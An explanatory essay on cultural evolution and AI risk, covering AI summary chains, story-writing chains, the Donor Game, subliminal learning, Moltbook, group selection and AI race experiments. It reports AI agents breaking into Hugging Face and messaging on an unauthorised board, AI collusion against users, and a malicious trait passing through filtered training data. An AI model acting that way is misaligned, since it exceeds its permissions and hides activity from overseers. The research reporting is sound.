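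Disagreement also faded from the texts. A text that gave three views on data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average, and 41% of the final versions no longer mentioned any trade-off. When four arguments about a housing policy shared a text, the ones that people tend to find weak lost the most. They survived much better when each had a text to itself. The model showed little consistent preference for either side of the policy, so a test for political bias could have missed the loss of minority arguments.

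The results for emotion complicate the earlier finding that AI systems favour bad news. Anger and anxiety mostly survived 100 steps between AI agents, but disgust turned into hope or anxiety. Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to pass the message on to a human reader. The share of anxious texts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27% in that single step, and most of the others became hopeful. They suspect that training a model to be helpful teaches it to be positive with people.

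This could matter for existential risk because warnings about rare disasters depend on the details that disappeared. Suppose an engineer reports a 2% chance of a serious failure, explains why two colleagues disagree, and sounds worried. After several AI summaries, her manager might read only a calm statement that the team is managing some risks. In reading tests with about 200 people for each kind of text, those who read the AI-transmitted versions found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

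However, nobody has shown that real warnings pass through 100 summaries, and the researchers asked for "the important parts", so some of the loss follows from their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a way to check this by running the same chain under three sets of instructions, one with no mention of accuracy. Companies can also keep the original document and link to it, so the manager can read what the engineer wrote.

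As well as losing true claims, a chain can preserve a false one, as happened with the glue recipe. A text can repeat a claim to reject it, so *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) separately measures whether a text contains, rejects or endorses a claim.

None of these experiments measured how many people come to believe an idea because AI systems repeat it. That is the quantity a in the toy model of harmful ideas, R = bT + a, and Kulveit's worst case depends on it.

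### People and AI in one chain

Most real transmission involves both people and machines. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of a short story into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, a different person did each stage. In others, a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did each one. A third group had a person in one role and AI in the rest. The study included 333 people, who contributed to 427 versions of stories.

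Independent readers rated the finished AI stories more creative than the human ones, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35. But the AI stories were much more alike, scoring 0.19 on a measure of how much stories written from the same prompt differ in meaning, compared with 0.53 for the human stories. Two AI chains that had no contact with each other both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

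When revising, people often cut or transformed parts of the plot, whereas AI agents mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was already there. The effect of including one person in a chain of AI agents therefore depended on that person's position. When a person wrote the plan, the stories became more varied without losing their high ratings, and the later AI stages preserved the variety. A human reviser also increased variety but lowered the ratings. People who wrote the draft or the reviews made less difference.

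This is encouraging because it suggests that people can keep shaping culture with a small share of the work if they choose the direction. It also gives less reason to hope that people will correct strange ideas as they retell them. Reviewers could comment on each story twice, but their comments increased variety less than one plan written at the start.

Variety matters for existential risk because a society can recover from a bad idea more easily if some groups never adopt it. The study doesn't show that AI is removing that protection. Its stories were a few hundred words long, and readers' preferences didn't affect which stories spread. A writer with a real audience might also reject an AI draft that resembled everyone else's.

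### Which writing AI systems choose

AI systems can both retell ideas and select among them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, where a person had described one item and a language model had described the other. On average, the models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If those descriptions were simply better, the human judges should have preferred them just as strongly.

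A modest preference could spread quickly if sellers imitated whatever got chosen. Suppose AI shopping assistants compare random pairs of descriptions and pick the AI-written one 60% of the time when the pair is mixed. If each new generation of descriptions copies the winners, the share of AI-written ones, p, follows

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

This is the equation from the headphones example, again with B = 0.2, so AI-written descriptions would grow from 10% of the market to more than half in twelve rounds, whether or not buyers liked them. (The 60% is an invented figure.)

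In a market like this, people who write their own product descriptions would lose sales, which fits the account of gradual disempowerment. But they could have an AI system rewrite their descriptions, and then the bias would determine who writes the advertisements rather than who makes the products. Laurito and colleagues tested choices between descriptions, so we don't yet know how much a real seller loses, or whether a company could train the bias out of its assistant.

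### Cooperation across generations

Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity would make AI systems cooperate with people. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested the easier question of whether AI systems cooperate with one another. They used the Donor Game, which economists use to study people who help strangers.

In one experiment, twelve AI agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents are paired at random, and one agent in each pair may give some of its resource to the other, which receives twice that amount. The roles switch in the next round. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor. Giving can benefit the donor only if its future partners, which see information about its past behavior, reward generosity.

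Everyone still has 10 units after 12 rounds if nobody gives anything, but the average rises above 30,000 if every donor gives everything. Yet each agent does best by keeping its own units while the others give.

After 12 rounds, Vallinder and Hughes kept the six richest agents and replaced the others. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, so successful strategies could spread. The researchers repeated this for ten generations. They compare the process to users abandoning an AI assistant that does badly, or a company replacing the assistant's instructions.

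Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to reward cooperation and punish free riders. Some agents considered how another agent's earlier partners had treated others, since it can be reasonable to refuse to help a cheat. GPT-4o agents became less trusting with each generation. When the experimenters let agents pay to punish others, only the Claude societies earned more as a result. Different runs of the same model turned out differently, apparently because of the strategies the first agents happened to choose.

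All three models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors. Later tests also give no reason to assume that more capable models cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, contributed much less than some conventional models.

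The Donor Game also makes it easy to learn a partner's reputation, because the experimenters supply accurate records. In the standard theory, helping only those with a good record can resist free riders if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's record, b is the benefit of help and c is its cost. If the benefit is twice the cost, donors need to know the record more than half the time. Agents outside the laboratory may have to rely on what others tell them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies agents that share reputations through gossip. If gossip lost its qualifications as quickly as the library article did, a doubtful accusation could soon be treated as fact.

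Cooperation between AI agents could benefit people, for example by helping self-driving cars avoid traffic jams, but Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that it could also help AI systems collude against their users. No humans took part in the game, and nothing the agents did could hurt anyone outside it. A high score therefore shows that a model can build social norms, but not whose interests those norms would serve.

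### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, a person could read what the AI systems passed on. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

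Harmful traits could spread in the same way. The researchers used a "teacher" model that had learned to give malicious answers, and removed from its output numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The "student" trained on the filtered output still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time.

The explanation lies in the models' weights. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount d. The matrix J describes how the model's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd. When the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

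ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the student's change by the teacher's:

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. The examples don't need to mention owls, because imitating the teacher's numbers also shifts the weights that affect the choice of animal.

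The calculation also suggests that the effect should fail if the two models start from different weights, because the same change d wouldn't necessarily affect the student's behavior in the same way. In the experiments, traits generally passed only between models with the same starting point. For example, numbers generated by a small OpenAI model didn't affect a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect also failed when the student was given the numbers in a prompt instead of being trained on them.

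Subliminal learning is therefore more like inheritance than infection. It could matter when a company trains a new model on the output of an older one from the same family, since removing suspicious text might not remove an unwanted trait. It gives no reason to expect hidden traits to spread from one company's models to another's, or from a chatbot to its users. The researchers deliberately created simple traits and didn't show that a complicated tendency, such as a long-term plan to deceive developers, would pass to the new model and persist through the safety training that usually follows.

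### When AI agents meet online

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026, seemed to show AI culture outside the laboratory. Only AI agents were supposed to post there. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and begun to complain about humans.

Much of this was less spontaneous than it looked. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software activated the agents at regular intervals, so an agent that posted irregularly had probably received instructions from its owner. None of the famous episodes Li analyzed began with a clearly autonomous agent.

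Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that AI agents develop hostile beliefs when left alone. It does show that people will quickly build a channel through which such beliefs could spread, and that observers may struggle to tell who started them. Agents can also create their own channels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind July's intrusion into Hugging Face had exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board.

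### Changes in human speech and play

Researchers eventually have to study people to find out how AI affects human culture. Simulating people with language models is cheaper but unreliable. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng and Yao, 2026) tested models on 30 social experiments based on classic human studies. The best model scored 0.847 when it only had to judge what people would do, but 0.453 when it simulated the participants and the researchers looked for the original effect. Results worsened as the causal chain got longer, which is a particular problem for studying culture.

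Go provides some of the best evidence that contact with AI changes people. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players copied some of the program's moves, but they also invented moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had used. Contact with AI made this part of human culture more inventive, which is the opposite of what happened in the story chains.

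Go players find out whether a new move works by winning or losing, but people who adopt a political opinion or a view about the future of humanity get no such result. Go is therefore better evidence that AI can change expert culture quickly than that people will keep only the changes that are good for them.

Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of recorded talks and podcast episodes in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). They identified words that ChatGPT favours when it edits text, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and found that people began to say them more often after the chatbot's release in November 2022. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had edited, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues who used it.

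The study shows that an AI system's habits can reach human speech within a couple of years, without a campaign to spread them. The spread of "delve" is harmless, and people can adopt a word without adopting any belief that comes with it. A similar study of beliefs would be harder because researchers would need to separate AI's influence from news, politics and everything else that changes people's minds.

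Measuring this transmission may also become harder with time. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, point out that researchers measure culture with the same kinds of model that now help to produce it. They argue that this makes a culture's future harder to predict even as descriptions of its present improve. Because AI now helps to produce culture, there are also fewer people each year whose speech and opinions it hasn't influenced and who could serve as a comparison group.

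## Can selection between groups favour safer uses of AI?

A practice can harm the people who adopt it and still benefit their group. Suppose an AI company tests each new model for an extra month. It loses sales to its rivals at home, but foreign customers come to trust the whole country's AI industry a little more. Competition between countries may therefore encourage the extra testing even though competition between companies discourages it.

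Multilevel selection acts at the same time between individuals within groups and between groups. In cultural group selection, cultural variants spread because the groups that hold them outgrow or outlast other groups, or attract more imitators. Charles Darwin suggested something similar when he wrote that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes.

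Kline, Waring and Salerno (2017), in *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science*, describe three ways selection between groups can happen. A group may prosper and grow while others shrink. Members of other groups may copy what a successful group does. Or people may leave a badly run group for a better one and take up its habits. Copying and migration don't require any group to die out, so they can work faster than one tribe replacing another.

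### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price developed in the early 1970s, divides the change in a trait into selection between groups and selection within them:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here z is the trait, which might be 1 for a cautious developer and 0 for a reckless one, so the average z̄ is the share of cautious developers. w is fitness, and w̄ is its average across everyone. W and Z are a group's average fitness and average trait. A covariance is positive when high values of one variable go with high values of the other, and E is the average over groups.

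In words, the change in the trait, multiplied by average fitness, equals selection between groups plus selection within groups. This version assumes that people copy the trait accurately. The full equation adds a term for changes they make while copying.

Suppose two countries have equal numbers of AI developers, with 80% of them cautious in one country and 20% in the other. Cautious developers make customers trust their country's products more, which benefits every developer there, but being cautious puts a developer at a disadvantage. If p is the cautious share in a country, reckless developers there have fitness 1 + p and cautious ones have 0.8 + p.

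| | Mostly cautious country | Mostly reckless country | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious share at the start | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Fitness of reckless developers | 1.80 | 1.20 | |
| Fitness of cautious developers | 1.60 | 1.00 | |
| Average fitness | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Cautious share one round later | 0.780 | 0.172 | 0.529 |

Caution becomes less common within each country but more common overall, because the mostly cautious country grows by 64% and the other by only 16%. The mostly cautious country now contains about 59% of all developers.

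The Price equation gives the same answer. The covariance between groups is 0.072 and the average covariance within them is −0.032, which add up to 0.040. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.40 gives a rise of 0.029.

If both countries start with a cautious share of 0.5, they grow at the same rate and the covariance between them is zero. Only selection within countries remains, which lowers the cautious share to 0.464. Group benefits therefore help caution spread only if countries differ in their cautious share.

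The rise in the first example doesn't last either. If the two countries never exchange developers or ideas, the overall share of cautious developers peaks at about 60% after five rounds and drops below 50% in the eleventh. By then, almost all developers are in the country that began as mostly cautious, and reckless developers have been gaining ground there the whole time. Caution survives only if something protects it inside the group, such as companies shunning a reckless member or newcomers conforming to the local majority.

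### AI as a complement or a substitute

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to two ways of using AI. For example, someone with an essay to write uses AI as a complement if she asks a chatbot for suggestions and then writes the essay herself, and as a substitute if she asks for the essay and perhaps edits the result.

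Their model extends Henrich's 2004 model of how skills accumulate over generations. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. The typical shortfall is α, and β measures how widely the results vary.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI helps people produce competent work but makes their work more alike. In one of their comparisons, using AI as a complement reduces the shortfall in competence by 20% and the variation in people's work by 5%, while using it as a substitute reduces both by half.

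Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000 people copy the same person. The average learner falls short of that person by α − 0.577β. The best of the learners can expect to surpass that person by β(0.577 + ln N) − α. For groups in which everyone uses AI in the same way, this gives:

| Use of AI | Average learner's shortfall | Best learner's expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.53 | 2.76 |
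| Substitute | 0.36 | 1.37 |

People who use AI as a substitute do better on average than their neighbours. But the next generation learns from the best person, not the average one. A group that uses AI this way produces fewer exceptional people to learn from, so it advances about half as fast.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated each kind of population 100 times, starting with 10% of people using AI. The populations with substitute users were ahead at first, but those with complement users overtook them after 18 generations.

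In the model, people also copy each other's way of using AI. Each person compares skills with somebody chosen at random and is more likely to switch to that person's way of using AI if that person is more skilled. When anyone can copy anyone, substitute use takes over. Both kinds of AI use beat no AI, but substitute use spreads among complement users because substitute users have higher skills in every generation.

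Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups to see whether grouping could change the outcome. One group began without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned skills only within their group but could sometimes copy an AI habit from another group. In one run, 85% of the encounters in which people could copy an AI habit were restricted to their own group, and complement use spread to all three groups. Substitute use prevailed when there was no restriction.

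That result may have been due to chance. When they ran the simulation 100 times at each of several levels of restriction, complement use came to dominate only when more than about 90% of encounters were restricted to members of the same group. Below that, complement users sometimes spread by chance, but substitute users later displaced them. Unrestricted encounters can be with anyone in the population, including members of the same group, so with three equal groups, a 90% restriction means that only about 7% of encounters are between groups.

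Few real groups are that isolated. An illustrator can watch a video to learn how illustrators in other countries use AI. A research institute with its own training programme might come closer, but its isolation would also mean that good ideas from outside reach it more slowly.

The model is about the loss of cultural diversity. It includes no deaths and no harm from AI systems, and the "skill" in it could be songwriting or safety engineering. It bears on existential risk only indirectly, because a society that produces fewer unusual ideas may be slower to solve new problems, including dangerous ones.

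Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's model lacks strong empirical support. Their assumption about variety is more secure because it agrees with other findings. Li and colleagues, for example, found that readers preferred AI-written stories, which were also much more alike. The model leaves out the possibility that AI might let people complete each round of learning faster. With the numbers above, substitute users would catch up if they completed about two rounds for every one that complement users did.

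The advantage of complement use also depends on the type of skill. It is smaller where a skill is hard to learn and beginners tend to make the same mistakes. Zhong and colleagues give advanced mathematics as an example. In such cases, the help AI gives ordinary learners can be worth more than the variety it removes.

### When competition between groups rewards speed

In the two-country example, caution rose because the cautious country prospered, but competition between countries or companies can also reward recklessness. Suppose the country with more reckless developers captures markets sooner or builds better weapons, so that reckless developers have fitness 2 − p and cautious ones 1.8 − p, where p is the cautious share of a country's developers. If the two countries again start with cautious shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the overall cautious share falls from 0.500 to 0.400.

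Selection between the countries now causes more than three quarters of this decline. Differences between the groups, which helped caution before, now hurt it. If both countries started at 0.5, caution would fall only to 0.464. So we need to know what makes groups win as well as whether they compete.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in an AI race. They paired strangers online and told them to imagine running competing technology companies. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development advanced a company by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more each round, at 2 to 2.4 units instead of 0.6 to 1.

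The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional one, for an average of nine rounds. The company that had advanced furthest won 100 units, or 50 if the two companies tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

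These rules make caution hard to sustain even when the risk is high. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and, under the 90% rule, has only a 10% chance of a setback, so can expect 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe under that rule, they can expect about 7 units each. Under the 10% rule, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

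Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. Players acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often under the 10% rule, which the researchers added later.

The main findings are patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for after 338 people had made their choices, so they are more leads for further research than established results. The clearest is that players tended to follow their rivals. For example, if a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when the two were level and both had just chosen Safe, the study's estimates imply that the chance would rise to about 65% if the rival had just chosen Unsafe instead. A different statistical model, planned in advance, gave a weaker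 association that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with more Unsafe choices by players who were ahead.

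Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last move. With strong selection, always choosing Unsafe did best under the 10% rule, starting Unsafe and then copying under the 60% rule, and starting Safe and then copying under the 90% rule. But the model matched the real players only when selection was so weak that players had a 62% chance of switching to a strategy that earned 50 units more, compared with a 50% chance of switching to one that earned the same. The match is therefore only modest evidence for the model.

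Every player in the experiment faced a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Players also risked only their own winnings. A company whose AI system could harm other people would have even less self-interest in being cautious, unless it had to pay for the damage.

Still, developers plausibly tend to copy their rivals, whether those rivals are careless or cautious. A developer may skip a test because a rival skipped one, or feel able to wait because a rival is waiting. A lead can also make it easier for a developer to be cautious. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, the company would pause only if it were well ahead.

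### The dispute over group selection

Most biologists rejected group selection of genes in the 1960s. A gene that makes its carriers sacrifice themselves for the group tends to disappear, because members without it receive the benefits without making the sacrifice. Even in a group made up entirely of self-sacrificing members, the descendants of one selfish immigrant could replace the others. Migration also mixes genes between groups, which leaves few differences between them for selection to act on.

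Supporters of cultural group selection, including Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, argue that culture avoids much of this problem. An immigrant brings her genes but may adopt the local customs, especially if people conform to the majority or punish those who don't. Groups can then remain different even when people move between them. Richerson and his colleagues think that competition between such groups has helped produce societies in which millions of unrelated people cooperate.

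The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, calls this use of the term a "loose metaphor". Natural selection explains how things can look designed when nobody designed them, and he argues that cultural groups lack three features that give the theory its power. People usually call a group successful because it is large, rich or powerful, not because it has left more copies of itself, as a successful gene does. Leaders choose laws and military tactics for a purpose, unlike mutations, which arise regardless of their effects. And the Roman Empire grew by conquering its neighbours itself, rather than through a long line of slightly altered copies, which is how genes succeed.

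Pinker thinks calling this selection adds little to historians' observation that some societies have traits that help them expand. He compares it to saying that touch-tone phones replaced dial phones through "telephone selection". He also points out that a group can benefit from its members' sacrifices without anyone having evolved a willingness to make them. For instance, it can conscript soldiers or persuade young men to become suicide attackers.

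In *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*, the biologists West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011) attribute much of the disagreement about cooperation to misunderstandings of how natural selection works. Richerson and his colleagues interpret the biologists' objection as a distinction between two kinds of cause. A bird may migrate because the days are getting shorter, but it has that response because its ancestors that migrated left more offspring. If culture is only a cause of the first kind, a mechanism through which evolved minds produce behaviour, it can't explain why cooperation evolved.

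Supporters can reply that culture sometimes changes which genes succeed. When people began to keep dairy animals, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the genes for doing so became more common. This shows that culture can direct genetic evolution, but not that competition between groups led to the spread of genes for cooperation.

Some critics accept that culture evolves but doubt the mechanisms that are supposed to keep groups different. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which conformity makes it harder for helpful behaviour to evolve, because people also conform when the majority is selfish. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) concludes that cultural groups certainly compete, but that people seem to judge and reshape norms to suit themselves instead of adopting them without question.

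Local competition can also weaken selection between groups. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* cites a model by Akdeniz and van Veelen in which groups compete mainly with their neighbours. If cooperative groups tend to be near other cooperative groups, they often face opponents as strong as themselves, which cancels some of the advantage of cooperating. This makes costly cooperation harder to sustain, though not impossible.

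*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) provides some direct evidence on the other side. It reports a study of 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan herding peoples, who were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose culture resembled their own. The theory predicts this if selection acts on cultural differences, but there are other possible explanations, such as people finding it easier to trust others whose customs they understand.

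Much of this dispute is about how human nature evolved, and AI policy doesn't depend on settling it. Companies could copy a safer use of AI from one another even if Pinker is right that nobody should call this natural selection. But two of the criticisms matter for AI policy. Because leaders act on purpose, a company may promote a safety rule that mainly burdens its rivals, as Smith's conclusion would suggest. Pinker's point about success is also a reason not to assume that the groups that become richest or most powerful are the ones with safe practices.

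### How to measure selection between groups

Kline and colleagues warn that a practice may benefit a group without having spread for that reason. To show that the benefit caused the spread, researchers need evidence that groups differ in the practice, that the difference affects how the groups fare, and that the practice spreads as a result.

Suppose every hospital in one region has a doctor check an AI system's diagnoses. If each hospital started because its insurer offered a discount, selection between individual hospitals explains the practice. If hospitals in other regions later copy the practice because the first region had fewer deaths, selection between regions has contributed to its spread. If a national government orders the checks everywhere, there may be no selection between regions.

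A rough test uses a quantity called F_ST, the fraction of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if all groups have the same mixture of members and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. A trait that is costly to individuals but good for groups can spread if

c/b < F_ST/(1 − F_ST)

where c is the cost to individuals compared with other members of their group, and b is the net benefit to the population.

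In the original two-country example, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36 and the right-hand side is about 0.56. The cost is 0.2 and the net benefit is 0.8, so the left-hand side is 0.25. Caution spreads because the left-hand side is smaller. If the cautious shares were 0.72 and 0.28 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, F_ST would fall just below 0.2 and caution would begin to decline.

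When groups differ less, the benefit has to be much larger. It must be more than 9 times the cost if F_ST is 0.1, and more than 99 times if F_ST is 0.01. In 2009, Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared survey answers and genetic data from neighbouring populations and found that F_ST was about ten times higher for culture than for genes. This makes group selection more plausible for culture, but researchers would need to measure F_ST separately for each practice. AI companies hire from one another and read the same research, so their safety practices may differ less than national customs do.

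The F_ST test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Kline and colleagues prefer the Price equation, which uses similar data to measure how strong selection is at each level. For AI, researchers could record which organisations in each group use a practice, what they lose by using it, how each organisation and group fares, and how this changes over several years. A practice whose covariance with success is negative within groups but positive and larger between them would fit the argument for group selection. These data alone wouldn't establish the cause, because a country's wealth might allow both more growth and more caution.

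Such a study would be hard to do for the most advanced AI developers, since there are only a handful in a few countries and one company's bad year could reverse the result. Studying the thousands of hospitals, banks and schools that use AI would be more practical, but would mostly capture ordinary failures. A catastrophe that affected every group at once would leave no safer group to copy.

Researchers rarely see one group copy another, so *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* suggests using records of which groups adopted a practice. Some practices are easier to imitate than others. A fishing gang can see the radio antennas on a neighbouring gang's boats but not its effective bookkeeping system, which may spread only because gangs without one fail. Similarly, an AI company can read a rival's published safety policy without learning how carefully the rival's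 staff follow it.

Companies may copy only the appearance of safety. Kline and colleagues describe a similar problem with the labels that certify coffee or timber as sustainable. Sustainable methods cost more, so a farmer who adopts them alone may go out of business, but farmers who share a trusted label can charge higher prices. Companies outside the scheme then put words like "natural" on their own packaging. A researcher who counted labels would conclude that sustainable farming was spreading even if most of the new labels did not reflect sustainable methods. A study of AI safety would therefore need to inspect what organisations do as well as what they publish.

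## What can cultural evolution do when humanity as a whole is at risk?

Selection between groups needs at least two groups, and some of them have to survive. When all of humanity is at risk, there is only one group, human civilisation, so the term for selection between groups in the Price equation is zero. If that civilisation dies out, nobody is left to copy a safer one.

Suppose people lived on 1,000 planets. Half the planets follow a careful rule about dangerous technology, with a 1% chance of extinction per century, and half follow a reckless rule, with a 10% chance. After ten centuries, about 452 of the careful planets and 174 of the reckless ones still have people. The careful share of surviving planets has risen from 50% to 72%, even if nobody understands why the rule works. This can't happen with a single planet, because it keeps its rule until its people change their minds or die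 out. People also can't learn much from their own planet's history, because everyone on the 626 surviving planets can look back on a thousand years without an extinction, whichever rule they followed.

People can still learn from smaller accidents, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But this helps only if the small accidents come first and resemble the large one. Unlike extinction, a permanent loss of human control would leave survivors, but they might understand the mistake and be unable to correct it.

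### How groups became able to endanger everyone

*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) argues that competition between groups gave humanity its power over the planet and may now prevent it from using that power safely. The paper is about the environment, though Szathmáry also co-wrote *Evolvable AI*.

Waring and colleagues describe a ratchet that starts when a group finds a way to get more out of its surroundings, such as irrigation. The group can then feed more people, so it grows and displaces its neighbours or gets them to copy it. A larger group needs more resources and is better able to find new ways of getting them. The largest settlements had about 1,000 people when farming began, and the largest city today has about 25 million. Waring and colleagues think this process may be an unfinished major evolutionary transition,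 in which culture replaces genes as the main store of useful information and groups replace individuals as the main unit of organisation.

Rules for managing a resource tend to arrive later than tools for exploiting it. Whalers had ships long before governments had treaties to limit whaling, and a society could regulate air quality across a continent only once it governed that continent. For most of history people could survive this delay, because no group was powerful enough to damage the whole planet. Since the industrial revolution, single groups have been able to affect all the others, for instance by emitting greenhouse gases or using nuclear weapons.

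Protecting the whole planet would require global rules. Selection could produce them if there were many global societies, each with its own planet, but "we have only one patch", as Waring and colleagues put it. Meanwhile, selection among existing countries and companies tends to favour those that take more resources. Waring and colleagues contrast a future in which societies cooperate enough to create global rules with one in which competition for resources favours ever more aggressive groups. They think current trends lead towards the second.

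Waring and colleagues have modest evidence about selection today. Countries with higher scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, emit more carbon per person, and among large companies, those with more revenue emit more in total. The researchers infer that selection probably favours higher emissions. But bigger companies emit more partly because they are bigger, and a prosperous country doesn't necessarily leave more copies of itself, as Pinker would point out. Waring and colleagues call their theory new and untested, and don't propose building policy on it alone.

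### What carries over from the environment to AI

Much of this argument applies to AI. There is still only one planet, a single company or government might affect everyone on it, and rules may lag behind capabilities. Waring and colleagues also point out that companies come and go much faster than states. The world has about 200 countries, which last about 250 years each, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. States can change their laws without collapsing, but we should expect AI companies to adapt to their markets faster than governments adapt to AI companies.

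The biggest difference between climate change and AI risk is how the harm adds up. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources, so one country that refuses to cut its emissions does limited damage, and a treaty that most countries obey is still useful. But if one uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that 99% of developers obeyed might fail completely.

Some features of AI make cooperation easier than it is on climate change. Almost everyone uses energy from fossil fuels, but only a few companies can build the most advanced AI systems. A polluter also passes most of the harm on to others, whereas a developer that lost control of a dangerous system could be among its victims. Even a selfish developer therefore has some reason to be careful, if it believes the danger is real.

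The timescales are also very different. Waring and colleagues place human extinction through growing competition in the very distant future, and say that a full evolutionary transition might take thousands or millions of years. We can't use their theory to predict whether AI will be dangerous in the next decade, but it does give us a reason not to expect global protections to appear unless people deliberately build them.

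### Deliberate choice in place of selection

Richerson and colleagues accept that humanity has no competitor to learn from. They write that in a science-fiction world, competition between planets might solve global problems, with terrible consequences for the losers, but that in reality "we are presumably on our own". They argue that people can instead foresee a disaster and agree to change the rules before it happens.

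They don't think human inventiveness is enough to protect humanity. In some of the models they review, population growth speeds up invention, which allows more growth. The most common stable outcome in one set of these models is a world without humans. The people in the models invent when resources run short and adopt other people's inventions, but nobody plans for the whole population, so individual ingenuity helps cause the problem. The models show what happens without collective planning, but they aren't evidence that real governments would plan well.

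Richerson and colleagues also give a simple account of institutional change, in which a proposal succeeds once its supporters have more political power than its opponents. Suppose each opponent of an AI law has twice as much influence as each supporter. With 60% support the law fails, because the 40% who oppose it have a third more influence in total. It passes only when support exceeds two thirds. Public opinion can therefore shift for years without changing the law, until one more small shift is enough to change it. They cite gay marriage as a reform that came suddenly in this way. On climate change, they say, most citizens support action, but the fossil fuel industry and its allies can still block all but small steps. A majority for action on AI could likewise form in time and still lack the power to act.

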